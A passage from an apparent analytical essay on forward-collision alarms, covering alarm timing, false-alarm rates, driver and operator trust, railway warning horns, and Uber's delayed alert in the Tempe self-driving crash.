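Lee and colleagues were surprised that some drivers seemed to ignore alarms that were always right, and they suggested distrust or misunderstanding as possible reasons. Late alarms may explain much of this. Of the 46 warned responses they attributed to poor compliance, 29 were late-alarm cases in a group that released the accelerator at 2.28 seconds on average. That is about 0.9 seconds after the typical late alarm, which is an ordinary response time.

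An alarm can also help drivers who are already watching the road. In a second experiment, 20 more drivers faced the milder braking situations without the counting task. The early alarm cut their collision rate from 14.2% to 0.7%, compared with a drop from 37.9% to 2.1% for distracted drivers in the same situations.

Lee and colleagues also tried other settings in a model of driver behaviour, and about 1.5 seconds and 0.4 g again gave the best results, though the model did not count the extra false alarms. In *Effect of Warning Timing on Collision Avoidance Behavior* (McGehee, Brown and colleagues, 2002), 30 distracted drivers came upon a stationary vehicle with no alarm, an alarm that assumed a response time of 1.5 seconds, or one that assumed 1.0 second. Drivers with the alarm that assumed 1.5 seconds, which sounded earlier, had fewer and milder crashes than either of the other groups.

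### How much of the extra time people use

When an alarm sounds earlier, the response may move forward by a smaller amount. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, showed 46 young drivers short dashcam clips and asked them to press a key for the side on which a hazard appeared. Beeps came between half a second before the first visible sign of danger and a tenth of a second after it. When the beep came at the first sign, people responded 0.29 seconds after it. When it came half a second earlier, they responded only 0.21 seconds sooner, presumably because there was less to see when it sounded. Every clip in that experiment contained a hazard, and the benefit disappeared in a second experiment that included false alarms.

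When the hazard is already visible, people use nearly all of the extra time an earlier alarm gives them. *Driver-Vehicle Interfaces for Advanced Crash Warning Systems* (Lerner, Singer and colleagues, 2015) tested alarms set to sound 3.5 or 2.1 seconds before collision, using 96 distracted drivers in a simulator with a stopped vehicle ahead. Drivers looked up with 2.4 seconds left after early alarms and 1.1 seconds left after late ones. They braked somewhat faster after late alarms, but not by enough to make up for the lost time. Their minimum time to collision averaged 0.72 seconds with early alarms and 0.05 seconds with late ones. These results are consistent with the braking required. At 44 mph, a driver who responds 1.5 seconds after an alarm at 2.1 seconds would need to brake at about 1.7 g, which no ordinary car can do. After an alarm at 3.5 seconds, 0.5 g would be enough.

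Experiments in real vehicles are rarer because someone has to act as the obstacle. *Evaluation of Heavy-Vehicle Collision Warning Interfaces* (Tidwell, Soccolich and Hanowski, 2026) describes one in which professional truck drivers followed a researcher's car at 45 mph on a closed road. The car braked at 0.6 g while the drivers were searching a cup holder behind them for a pen that was not there. Nobody had told them about the alarm, which sounded at a time to collision of three seconds. The 39 drivers who heard it braked an average of 1.13 seconds later, compared with 1.47 seconds after the same point for the 20 drivers without an alarm.

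The car travels about 22 feet in the 0.34 seconds gained. The gain is modest because the drivers without an alarm soon looked up anyway. In Tempe, the operator's last glance away lasted five seconds, so an alarm during it could have gained much more time. Drivers also varied widely around the average of 1.13 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.54 seconds, so an alarm timed to allow 1.5 seconds would probably still come too late for a fair number of them.

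Drivers may also have become slower to respond since 2008. In simulator experiments in 2008, 2014 and 2023, people drove for 15 minutes on a dark rural highway and then met a sudden hazard while reading numbers. The median response time with a standard alarm was about a quarter of a second longer in 2023 than in 2008. A few cautious drivers without an alarm reacted before they had finished reading in 2008, but none did in 2023. Growing complacency about alarms or a greater habit of looking at screens would explain this. With 16 drivers in each group, it could also be partly chance. If the change is real, an alarm timed for 2008 drivers now sounds about 16 feet too late at 44 mph.

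### Timing and trust

Drivers also trust late alarms less. Abe and Richardson (2004), in *The effect of alarm timing on driver behaviour*, compared early, middle and late alarms in a simulator. Drivers responded most promptly to early alarms and trusted late alarms less than the other two. Trust fell when the alarm sounded after a driver had begun to brake. In *Alarm timing, trust and driver expectation for forward collision warning systems* (Abe and Richardson, 2005), the promptness of the alarm affected trust more than the improvement in braking did, so a late alarm could lose drivers' trust even if it helped them.

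*The impact of trust on driver response to forward collision warning systems* (Abe, 2005), a doctoral thesis, found that late alarms could delay braking when drivers were following at a long distance, possibly because they were waiting for the alarm.

But drivers come to rely on early alarms. *The Human Factors of Forward Collision Warning Systems* (Abe and Richardson, 2005) reports an experiment in which drivers used to early alarms responded late when the alarm failed to sound, while those used to late alarms were unaffected. Drivers used to early alarms were also more inclined to respond to a false one. In a test car, an operator who trusts an early alarm will act on it promptly, but she may do worse than an operator without one when the sensors miss a pedestrian.

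### Warning in two stages

Giving two signals, a mild caution at the early threshold and an urgent warning at the late one, can make the choice between an early and a late alarm less stark. Jones and Hansman (2007), in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, reason that the caution prepares the driver to act well if the danger turns out to be real. In their simulator tests, hazards included a cyclist entering the lane and an oncoming car turning across the driver's path. Drivers who got an early caution responded earlier and more consistently, and avoided hazards more effectively, than those who got only the late warning. They also said they trusted the system, but a few simulator sessions cannot show whether they would still trust it after a month of cautions on their commute.

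The beep Templeton proposed would have been a caution of this kind, and a later, different sound could have signaled the operator to brake.

The two signals must not interfere with each other. In Lerner and colleagues' simulator, a mild alert shortly before an urgent warning did not necessarily slow drivers' responses, and sometimes it helped. Interference was least likely when the signals were at least a second apart and of different kinds, such as a sound followed by a tug of the seat belt. Lerner and colleagues call these findings highly tentative. If they hold, speed matters here as well, because with the 0.40 g setting for the caution and the 0.75 g setting for the warning, the signals would be 1.2 seconds apart at 44 mph but only 0.7 seconds apart at 25 mph.

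Matsuoka extends the idea with a continuous signal that starts early and grows stronger as the collision risk rises. Drivers found the signal acceptable at medium and high risk, but its effect at lower risk, when it would be active most often, needs to be tested in longer trials.

### Sound, light and touch

A light is the weakest alarm for someone who is looking away. Lerner and colleagues used a distraction task that turned drivers' heads at least 90 degrees to the right, and they warn that the task is unsuitable for testing displays outside the driver's view. The Tempe operator was looking down at the bottom of the centre console and could easily have missed a flash near the windscreen.

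A warning light can also draw drivers' eyes away from the road. When Tidwell and colleagues showed a warning symbol on the instrument panel together with the sound, about a fifth of the truck drivers looked at the symbol first. When the symbol came a second after the sound, all of them looked at the road first, although they braked no sooner.

People can hear an alarm wherever they are looking, but making it louder does not seem to make them respond faster. In a third experiment, Lee and colleagues gave 40 more drivers a tone at about 65 or 85 decibels and compared them with drivers who had heard it at 75. Loudness had no consistent effect on braking or collisions. The tone still has to be audible, however. On real roads, Lerner and colleagues found that people often missed alarms at 65 decibels when music was playing or the windows were open, but usually noticed those at 75.

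The character of the sound matters more. Over 90% of listeners judged a sound to be an urgent alarm if it had a base frequency between 1,000 and 2,500 hertz, at least three harmonics, and rapid pulses with little silence or fading between them. People in a simulator also braked faster for sounds with all these features. Such a sound would be useful in a test car, where the operator must immediately tell a collision alarm from a routine takeover request.

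Touch-based alarms work in noise and wherever the operator is looking. Lerner and colleagues had good results with a tightening seat belt and a brief pulse of the brakes, and weaker results with a vibrating seat, but they tried only one version of each. In a self-driving car, the operator might mistake a brake pulse for the system's own braking.

A signal can also tell people where to steer, which the operator in Tempe had to work out in about a second. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* (Arabian, Goodridge and Merat, 2025) tested 48 drivers in a simulated car with driver assistance. The screens went blank for about four seconds, and when the view returned, a truck was blocking part of the road. A voice said "left", "right" or "look" up to 0.6 seconds before the view returned. Drivers steered sooner and more accurately after a direction than after "look",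 and naming the free lane had particular advantages. They also steered faster when the word came earlier. But each driver went through 48 such trials and knew that an obstacle was coming, and a real car would have to identify the free side with certainty.

### From drivers to operators

Apart from that study, the experiments that measured braking or steering tested people who were driving the car themselves. Some of their findings should apply equally to an operator. A car needs the same distance to stop whoever is supervising it, and a sound should draw the eyes of a driver or an operator back to the road.

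The main gain that Lee and colleagues measured is harder to apply to operators, who have no accelerator to release because the system controls the speed. Uber told its operators to keep a foot near the brake, which could make them faster to brake than drivers. But an operator who looks up and sees a stopped car has to judge whether the system is about to brake, a decision that a driver does not face. The formula's 1.5 seconds do not include time for that decision, and experiments on supervised automation are needed to measure how long it takes.

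The experiments were also very short. Lee and colleagues' drivers spent about 30 minutes with the alarm and became more watchful after one emergency. Across all groups, the collision rate fell from 38.3% on the first drive to 12.5% on the second. The Tempe operator, by contrast, probably became less watchful after long experience of the same route.

With the early setting, operators would hear an alarm before many ordinary stops. Suppose a self-driving car approaches a queue at 44 mph and plans to stop at a routine 0.3 g. It doesn't need to start braking until it is about 222 feet away, but the 0.40 g alarm sounds at 265 feet. The developer could silence the alarm whenever the driving system already plans to brake. But the alarm would then depend on the plan being sound, and an alarm that leaves the braking to the operator matters most when the plan is flawed.

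A developer has an advantage over a carmaker because it knows who will be in the seat. In *Potential Benefits of an Adaptive Forward Collision Warning System*, Jamson, Lai and Carsten adjusted the timing of an alarm to each driver's reaction time. All 45 drivers were safer with an alarm, whether or not it was adjusted. During closed-course training like Uber's, a developer could sound the alarm while the car was driving itself, time each operator's responses, and use one of that operator's slower times in place of the 1.5 seconds.

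## What false alarms cost

An early alarm helps only if the operator still responds to it after months of use, and that depends partly on how often it has sounded when there was no danger. Even a system with excellent sensors and software can produce mostly false alarms, because real emergencies are rare.

### Rare hazards and good detectors

A hit is an alarm for a real hazard, a miss is a real hazard with no alarm, and a false alarm is an alarm with no real hazard. The software computes a measure of danger, such as the time to collision, and sounds the alarm when that measure passes a threshold. If designers set the threshold so that weaker evidence triggers the alarm, both hits and false alarms increase. To get more hits without more false alarms, they need better sensors or software.

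Allowing more false alarms can improve detection only slightly. *BATON* (2026) is a benchmark for predicting when control will pass between a driver and the car's automation. On the task where the models did best, one of them caught 28% of these transitions when its threshold allowed one false alarm per hour of driving, and 32% when it allowed two.

The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common hazards are. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives that share as

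$$P(H\mid A)=\frac{P(A\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(A\mid H)\,P(H)+P(A\mid S)\,P(S)}$$

where $H$ is a hazard, $S$ a safe situation and $A$ an alarm.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a test car meets one real emergency per 100,000 miles and that its alarm detects 99% of them. Suppose also that it gives one false alarm per 1,000 miles. Over 100,000 miles it gives 0.99 real alarms on average and 100 false ones, so only about 1% of its alarms are real. For half of them to be real, false alarms would have to become about a hundred times rarer:

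| One false alarm every | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 100 miles | 0.1% |
| 1,000 miles | 1% |
| 10,000 miles | 9% |
| 101,000 miles | 50% |
| 1,000,000 miles | 91% |

Catching the last 1% of emergencies would barely change these shares. An operator who drove 100 miles per shift would hear a false alarm about every ten shifts and a real one about every thousand shifts, or roughly every four years.

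Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, applied this reasoning to cars when reliable, low-cost radar was becoming available. They pointed out that collisions are so rare that even a sensitive alarm with a low false-alarm rate will seldom signal a true one, and that people's dislike of false warnings can make an alarm less effective.

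The same effect can make a laboratory result look better than it would on the road. *Hierarchical Spatio-Temporal Attention Network with Adaptive Risk-Aware Decision for Forward Collision Warning* reports a model that detected 89.6% of dangerous situations and sounded in 8.2% of safe ones. Its alarms were right 92.8% of the time, which is possible at those rates only if a little over half of the test situations were dangerous. If one situation in a thousand were dangerous, about 1% of its alarms would be right at those rates.

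### How often alarms are right on the road

Records from ordinary driving agree with the arithmetic. Seaman, Gershon and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Associations between Forward Collision Warning Severity and Driving Context*, had analysts review video of 2,033 collision alarms in two car models. The analysts judged a crash both possible and imminent in nine of them. Fourteen Tesla owners also heard 1,429 alarms in about 27,000 miles, or one every 19 miles, and analysts rated those on the same scale:

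| Analysts' judgement | Range Rover Evoque | Volvo S90 | Tesla Model S and X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash possible and imminent | 0.2% | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| Crash possible but not imminent | 4.2% | 31.3% | 7.8% |
| Crash unlikely | 94.7% | 57.2% | 66.7% |
| No relevant vehicle | 0.8% | 9.5% | 22.2% |

Counting only the top row as justified is too strict, because a good alarm should often sound before the driver has to react quickly. If the second row also counts, a third of the Volvo's alarms were justified. The ratings considered only other vehicles, so they are little help in judging alarms for pedestrians.

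Real vehicles, often in the next lane, triggered most of these alarms. If the drivers agreed with the analysts, these were unnecessary alarms, meaning alarms about a real object or situation that the person does not consider dangerous.

Alarms for stationary objects are false much more often. *Field Study of Heavy-Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems* (Grove, Atwood and colleagues, 2016) followed 150 trucks with two makes of equipment for over three million miles. For both makes, at least 97% of the alarms for stationary objects were false, often triggered by an overhead structure or an object beside a curve.

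A developer could suppress alarms in situations that produce many false ones, but this would also suppress some real ones. Seaman and colleagues estimated that when there was no vehicle ahead, 17% of alarms were not triggered by a relevant vehicle, a much higher share than in traffic. But an alarm suppressed on open roads would not have helped in the Tempe crash.

### False and unnecessary alarms

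Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, tested whether drivers treat these two kinds of mistake differently. In a simulator, 64 drivers aged 20 to 35 drove at 35 mph for about 27 minutes, and half of them also searched lists of phrases on a touchscreen. All of them met the same 17 events. Twelve were harmless, such as a parking car straightening up, and five required braking or steering.

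Sixteen drivers had no alarm, and sixteen had an accurate one that sounded only for the five dangerous events. Another sixteen had an alarm that also sounded for the twelve harmless events, so it was often unnecessary but always understandable. The remaining sixteen had an alarm whose twelve extra soundings came 100 metres before or after the harmless events and seemed random. In both groups with extra alarms, 29% of the alarms were for dangerous events.

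On a five-point scale, drivers rated their trust at 3.3 for the accurate system, 3.8 for the one that gave unnecessary alarms and 2.5 for the one that gave false alarms. The two higher scores did not differ reliably. Drivers braked for 82% of the unnecessary alarms and 35% of the false ones, though only the unnecessary alarms came when there was something visible to brake for.

Drivers used to unnecessary alarms braked more often than any other group in the dangerous events, apart from the last, which developed so suddenly that no alarm made a measurable difference. Drivers used to false alarms slowed down less than those with an accurate alarm and swerved more, much like drivers with no alarm. Even so, distracted drivers released the accelerator sooner with any of the three alarms than with none. The false alarms seem to have weakened drivers' willingness to brake more than their tendency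 to look up.

Lees and Lee attribute the difference to what drivers can learn from a mistake. Drivers can learn what the system reacts to from an unnecessary alarm, but they learn nothing from a random one. Their scheme also includes useful alarms that make no sense to the driver, who may therefore ignore them. An alarm in Tempe could have made no sense to the operator if it sounded before the operator had made out the dark figure.

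The experiment was small, with eight drivers for each combination of alarm and distraction. Drivers in the false-alarm group heard twelve false alarms in about 16 miles, roughly 170 times the rate of 0.45 per 100 miles that Lees and Lee cite from a road test with 66 drivers. They also warn that unnecessary alarms may annoy drivers over a longer period.

False beeps removed the benefit of an alarm in Song and Wolfe's laboratory task, but road tests give less support to the idea that people stop responding to alarms. In an NHTSA field test, drivers had mixed opinions of a collision alarm because of false alarms, but their acceptance was not significantly related to how often the alarm sounded. Grove and colleagues found no change in truck drivers' braking response times over their year-long study, although most of the alarms required no emergency action. Those times cover only the alarms that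 drivers responded to, and drivers did not respond to every valid alarm. Many were already braking when the alarm sounded, so a missing response does not always mean the driver ignored it.

An alarm's frequency probably matters as well as its accuracy. The Tempe operator's 73 autonomous trips on the test route come to about 800 miles if each was a full lap. At the illustrative rate of one false alarm per 1,000 miles, she would probably have heard one false alarm or none. She could hardly have learned to ignore the alarm from that, even though 99% of alarms would be false.

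### Annoyance and switching off

People can also turn an irritating alarm off, but few seem to. In Suncorp Group's *New AAMI Crash Index research*, one in five Australian drivers admitted to disabling a safety feature, and 69% of those drivers found such features annoying, distracting or too sensitive. Only 11% of those who had disabled a feature had turned down or disabled the collision alarm, which is about one driver in fifty overall. Autobody News' *More Drivers Embracing ADAS Features Like Lane Departure Prevention, Speed Alerts* reports that a collision alarm or automatic brake was on in 94% of nearly 2,400 American vehicles inspected, though drivers of many newer models cannot disable these systems.

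Lane alerts and speed alerts cause more trouble. ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) describes a survey of more than 500 German truck drivers, 56% of whom turned off lane-keeping assistance. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* concludes that redesign can help, since makers of American cars have largely fixed the lane alerts that drivers used to switch off.

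Safety ratings have added to the problem. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars in Europe, used to reward carmakers for fitting alerts without closely checking whether they sounded at the right times. Journal de l'Économie's *Euro NCAP modifie sa notation pour limiter les alertes sonores* reports that since January 2026 Euro NCAP has driven each car 2,000 kilometres on real roads to check this. Some models gave warnings up to three times as often as necessary. From 2029, excessive false warnings can lose a car points.

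A developer can stop its operators from switching an alarm off, but it can't make them take the alarm seriously.

### The horn in British train cabs

After a fatal crash at Harrow and Wealdstone in 1952, British Railways adopted the Automatic Warning System. Magnets on the track before a signal set off a bell in the cab if the signal is clear and a horn if it is not. If the driver does not press a button to acknowledge the horn within two to three seconds, the emergency brake comes on, according to the official *AWS & TPWS Handbook* (2015).

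Engineers designed the system for mechanical signals, but the railway later used it widely with colour lights with three or four settings. The horn sounds the same for a caution signal as for a red one. A driver on a crowded suburban line can run on caution signals all day and acknowledge hundreds of horns, few or none of which require an immediate stop. The driver acknowledges each horn by pressing a button, which also cancels the emergency brake, and pressing it can become automatic. The brake therefore protected passengers if a driver collapsed, but not if he pressed the button from habit and kept going. Some drivers did this and passed red signals, with fatal results.

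Each horn sounded for a real signal that was not showing clear, so these were not false alarms. In Lees and Lee's simulator, understandable alarms of this kind made drivers more responsive, but those drivers heard only twelve of them in half an hour. The railway also let its drivers silence the alarm without slowing down, and they got into the habit of doing so.

The horn was still worth having. In 1997, a high-speed train with its warning system switched off failed to slow for signals at Southall, in west London, and hit a freight train, killing seven people.

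In the early 2000s, Britain added the Train Protection & Warning System, which brakes a train automatically if it passes a red signal or approaches one too fast. Acknowledging the horn does not prevent this braking, but drivers developed habits around the new brake too. *Better safety, not more safety*, in Global Railway Review, describes automatic stops so common that drivers would reset the system with the old button, wait for the brakes to release and drive on without calling the signaller. One driver did this where two tracks merged into one, unaware that he had passed a red signal. A signaller radioed him in time to prevent a head-on collision.

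Queensland's railway uses the same warning system. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) criticised it for giving the same alarm at every restrictive signal, with no more urgent alert at red. In *Design of the automatic warning system (AWS)*, the ATSB warned that drivers could become so used to the alarm that it would be less effective. It made the same criticism in *Automatic warning system alert limitations*, a case it closed as "not addressed". In 2025, an anonymous informant alleged that drivers had been muffling the buzzers with stickers in most of one company's trains, according to the ATSB's *Alteration of train automated warning systems*.

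A button that lets the operator of a self-driving test car dismiss a collision alarm could create the same habit. The alarm would be safer if it stopped only when the operator braked or steered, or when the danger had passed.

### Different thresholds for sounding and braking

Since no threshold removes both misses and false alarms, designers have to weigh the costs of each. Let $C_{FA}$ be the cost of a false alarm, $C_M$ the cost of a miss, and $x$ the evidence from the sensors at a given moment. Sounding the alarm is the cheaper choice when $P(H\mid x)\,C_M$ is greater than $P(S\mid x)\,C_{FA}$. Applying Bayes' rule turns this into the threshold from signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling signals from noise:

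$$\frac{p(x\mid H)}{p(x\mid S)}>\frac{P(S)}{P(H)}\times\frac{C_{FA}}{C_M}$$

The left side is the likelihood ratio, how many times more probable the evidence is with a hazard than without one. The alarm should sound when this ratio exceeds the odds against a hazard multiplied by the ratio of the harm from a false alarm to the harm from a miss.

Suppose the odds against a hazard are 100,000 to 1 and a miss does 10,000 times as much harm as a false alarm. The alarm should sound when the likelihood ratio exceeds 10. Just above this threshold, the chance of a real hazard is only about one in 10,000, but the alarm is still worth sounding. So a high share of false alarms does not by itself show that designers have set the threshold badly.

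Hard braking needs stronger evidence than a beep does, because a false beep briefly irritates the driver, while false braking can cause a crash. If false braking is 100 times as harmful as a false beep, the likelihood ratio has to exceed 1,000 before the car brakes. In the equipment that Grove and colleagues tested, a larger share of automatic braking events than of urgent collision alarms came before a real conflict. The shares were 31% and 9% in one make, and 60% and 15% in the other.

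The harm attributed to a missed alarm should include only what the alarm would have prevented. If an operator could respond in time to only one alarm in ten, that harm falls to a tenth, and the likelihood ratio required to sound the alarm rises from 10 to 100. An automatic brake doesn't depend on the operator's response, so it loses less of its value when time is short. False alarms also do more harm if each one makes the operator less likely to respond to the next alarm. Both effects narrow the gap between the harm from a miss and the harm from a false alarm.

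Another way to reduce the harm from false alarms is to make them milder. In *Novel Interfaces That Enhance a Driver’s Ability to Perceive Forward Collision Risks*, Matsuoka, Nojiri and colleagues tested signals that grow stronger as the danger increases. Distracted drivers in a simulator braked 0.7 to 1.3 seconds sooner with these signals than with only a standard light that flashed 1.8 seconds before a collision.

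### Uber's reasoning

Uber's fear of false detections was a good reason to require strong evidence before braking hard, and watching the supposed hazard for another second is one way to get it. But sounding an alert requires much weaker evidence, so the same fear did not justify delaying the alert. By delaying it until the hazard had lasted through action suppression, Uber required at least as much evidence for an alert as for hard braking.

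The delay also used up the time in which an alert could have helped. Under Uber's braking limits, an emergency began about 2.1 seconds before impact for a car approaching a stationary obstacle at 44 mph, counting the time the brakes need to build up at the permitted rate. The operator would have had to brake at least 1.1 seconds before impact, so an alert at the start of the delay would have given her at most about one second to respond, and an alert at the end gave her none.

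If the obstacle didn't move, the braking needed to avoid it would increase during the delay. After the delay, the system could brake hard only if the danger had eased, for instance because a vehicle ahead had sped up. In a real emergency with a fixed obstacle, the operator would get a late alert and the vehicle would slow gently.

False alarms are a serious objection to relying on the alarm, but a weak objection to sounding it at all. Uber could argue that one second was too little time for an operator to respond to an alarm that was often false. She would have to brake without first checking for a hazard, and software that reacts to nonexistent objects produces the kind of random-seeming alarms that drivers in Lees and Lee's experiment distrusted. But even the distracted drivers who had heard many false alarms reacted sooner than those with no alarm. Uber could also have shown the detected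 object on the operator's tablet after each alarm, so that she could learn what the system reacted to.

In Tempe, an alarm at the start of the delay would probably have made little difference, because the software detected the emergency too late. It would have been more useful in emergencies that the software detected sooner.

After the crash, Uber phased out action suppression and told the NTSB that hard braking for falsely detected emergencies had not increased as a result. This suggests that the delay had not been essential. But by then Uber was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, with software that predicted pedestrians' paths better, so the result does not show how often the March 2018 software would have braked unnecessarily at 45 mph without the delay.

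Uber could have estimated the false alarm rate before deciding to keep the alarm silent, by counting how often action suppression began on ordinary trips and how often the hazard proved real. If the alarm would have sounded once per 100 miles, Uber's operators would have heard it about as often as the drivers in the road test that Lees and Lee cite. Uber would have had good reason to silence an alarm that sounded every mile, but also to doubt that the software was ready for public roads.

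## How people respond to alarms while supervising automation

Uber could have learned how often its operators would hear an alarm by counting false alarms, but not how they would respond. People supervising a self-driving car are in a worse position to respond than the drivers in most warning experiments, because supervisors have their feet off the pedals and may have their hands off the wheel. They also have to guess whether the car is about to brake by itself, and after many uneventful trips they will usually assume it is.

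Even drivers who have read the manual can misjudge when the automation will brake. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes BlueCruise, a driver-assistance system that lets drivers of Ford's Mustang Mach-E take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways. Its adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and distance, can slow for a stationary vehicle at lower speeds. Above 65 mph, it doesn't respond to vehicles its sensors have never detected moving. The owner's manual doesn't mention this, so a driver who has felt the car stop behind a queue in town could easily expect it to do the same at 70 mph.

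In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, people began to brake or steer significantly later with hands-off driver assistance than when driving themselves, and came closer to a collision. When they drove themselves, most acted before the hazard had fully developed.

### Automation complacency and rare failures

Researchers have found automation complacency in simulated industrial control, air traffic control and aviation crashes, and the NTSB found it in the grounding of a passenger ship. Complacency is milder when the monitoring task is simple and worse when the system seldom fails. Making the automation more reliable can therefore make its operator more likely to miss the remaining failures.

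Two laboratory results cited by the NTSB suggest that people can become much worse at detecting hazards when hazards are rare. In one experiment, half of the road clips contained a hazard, and younger viewers needed only about a quarter of a second of video to judge 80% of the clips correctly, while older viewers needed a little under half a second. In the other, only 1% of clips contained a hazard, which is still far more often than an operator meets an emergency, and viewers missed sudden and obvious hazards 57% of the time. The experiments also differed in other ways, so comparing them gives only a rough guide to the effect of rarity.

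In *Uber reported to have made an error tuning perception system*, Templeton gives the example of a test car that misses a hazard once every 100 miles and an operator who catches 999 out of 1,000 misses. One miss then gets past both of them every 100,000 miles. He adds that the operator's performance depends on the car's, because supervision becomes more boring as errors become rarer. If the developer made the car ten times better but the operator then caught only 99 out of 100 misses, the public would be no safer.

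An alarm could alert an operator who isn't watching when the hazard appears, but she still has to do several things after it sounds.

### From the alarm to the brake

When an alarm sounds, the operator has to look up, understand what she sees, decide that she must intervene, and then brake or steer. Experiments with distracted drivers showed that a sound usually gets people to look up.

Understanding the scene takes longer, and the time depends on how long the person has been looking away. The NTSB describes a simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens in which people drove manually. A hazard appeared about 2.5 seconds before a collision, and only after they had looked back at the road. Those who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds responded in 1.5 seconds on average and never crashed. Those who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took 2.0 seconds and crashed more often. The Volvo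 alarm in Tempe would also have given about 2.5 seconds of warning, and responding half a second later would have raised the impact speed from 13 to 32 mph. The operator's five-second glance was much longer than the glances in this comparison.

Operators also take longer to act if their hands are off the wheel. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* reports a simulator test in which driver assistance reached its limits in a bend. The 32 participants first had to take hold of the wheel, and their steering response times were between 1.18 and 1.74 seconds. All of them entered the oncoming lane. Hovering with hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake, as Uber required, should save some of this time if operators actually do it.

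Supervising differs most from driving in the decision to intervene. A person can be looking straight at an obstacle with both hands on the wheel and still wait for the car to avoid it.

### Drivers who watched the obstacle and hit it

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) studied this problem in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* with 106 Volvo employees who did not work on automation. On a Swedish test track, each supervised a Volvo XC90 for 30 minutes as it steered and controlled its own speed behind another car. The XC90 drove almost flawlessly. Then the car in front swerved around an obstacle, either a full garbage bag or an inflatable copy of a car.

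Two of the experiments, with 76 of the participants, tested whether people would avoid the obstacle. In both, the XC90 did not brake, steer or sound an alarm. The obstacle came into view briefly about 11 seconds before the car would reach it, and then the car in front hid it again. It was fully visible for the last 2.5 seconds. The top speed was 70 km/h (43 mph), so the drivers had about as much time and distance as the Volvo alarm would have given in Tempe, but they were already looking at the road.

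Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle. Neither training nor having to keep their hands on the wheel made much difference. Sixteen drivers had only read a short manual explaining that they were responsible for safety, and five of them crashed. The other 60 had taken a half-hour class with videos, one of which explained that the car might not detect an object in its lane and that they would have to brake or steer. Sixteen of these crashed. Half of the trained drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel, and nine of those 30 crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who could take their hands off. All the drivers received alerts when they looked away too much, and the alerts did keep their eyes on the road.

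Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, reviewed the videos of the same 76 drivers to find where their response failed. Both those who trusted the car to handle the obstacle and those who didn't typically showed surprise about 7.5 seconds before reaching it. But low-trust drivers typically began steering 1.9 seconds before the obstacle, and high-trust drivers 1.1 seconds before. Of the drivers who crashed, a third never touched the wheel, about half never steered and none braked.

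All 21 drivers who crashed were among the 46 who reported high trust. The 26 with low trust all avoided the obstacle, as did the four in between. Drivers rated their trust after the event, so some who crashed may have reported high trust to explain what they had done. But their accounts fit the timing. Of the 16 trained drivers who crashed, 11 said they had realised too late that they needed to act. One driver in the earlier group had been about to steer but thought the car would do it.

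People were probably more willing to wait because they knew they were in an experiment, two researchers were sitting in the back, and some thought that hitting a soft target would not be dangerous. The crash rate on a public road could be quite different. Still, the result strongly suggests that an alarm has to do more than bring the operator's eyes back to the road. About a quarter of these people were already looking at the road and needed a warning that the car was not going to act.

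### Takeover requests and sudden hazards

A takeover request means that the automation is about to stop. Zhang and colleagues' 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. If a beep had sounded 3.8 seconds before impact in Tempe, the operator could have taken about that long to respond.

The average combines very different situations, and people respond more slowly when they have more time. *It’s about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022) reports that in most experiments the request came as the hazard appeared, usually seven seconds before the car would reach it. The paper cites a literature review which estimates that each extra second of notice lengthens the takeover time by about 0.27 seconds, leaving about 0.73 seconds more to deal with the hazard.

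Pipkorn and colleagues tested what happens when people can finish taking over before the hazard appears. They repeated the test-track scenario with the inflatable car, but this time 33 people believed the car was fully driving itself and could read or use their phones. A hidden driver in the back was in control. The takeover request came either 18 or 9 seconds before the obstacle, and at least six seconds before the car in front swerved to reveal it. To take over, people held down two buttons on the wheel, and a recorded voice then told them to drive. Another 15 people steered the car themselves while using adaptive cruise control and got no takeover request.

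| Role before the obstacle appeared | Signal | Hit the inflatable car |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising a car that steered itself | None | 8 of 30 |
| Steering, with adaptive cruise control | None | 0 of 15 |
| Free to read or use a phone | Takeover request at 9 s | 0 of 17 |
| Free to read or use a phone | Takeover request at 18 s | 0 of 16 |

People who were free to ignore the road did better than people who had to watch it. The groups are small and come from separate experiments, but the difference between none of 33 and eight of 30 is unlikely to be chance. Pipkorn and colleagues attribute it to the takeover request, which made clear who was driving. Drivers with cruise control didn't need this signal, presumably because they had been steering all along. Those who got 18 seconds' notice also began braking earlier, in some cases before they could see the obstacle.

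UN Regulation No. 157 gives drivers time to take over from automated lane keeping systems, which drive in motorway traffic without constant supervision. If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the car must bring itself to a controlled stop. It must wait at least ten seconds after the request starts before it begins to stop, unless the car or the system has a severe fault. If a collision is imminent, the system itself must brake or swerve.

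A collision alarm cannot give an operator ten seconds' warning. At 44 mph a car covers 197 metres in that time, nearly twice the distance at which Uber's sensors first detected Herzberg. But a developer could make the alarm as clear as a takeover request by reserving one sound for cases where the operator must drive, and training operators to brake when they hear it. Uber's alert was less clear because it sounded as the system began to slow the car gently. An operator who felt the car slowing might well have concluded that the system was handling the situation.

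### Collision alarms with adaptive cruise control

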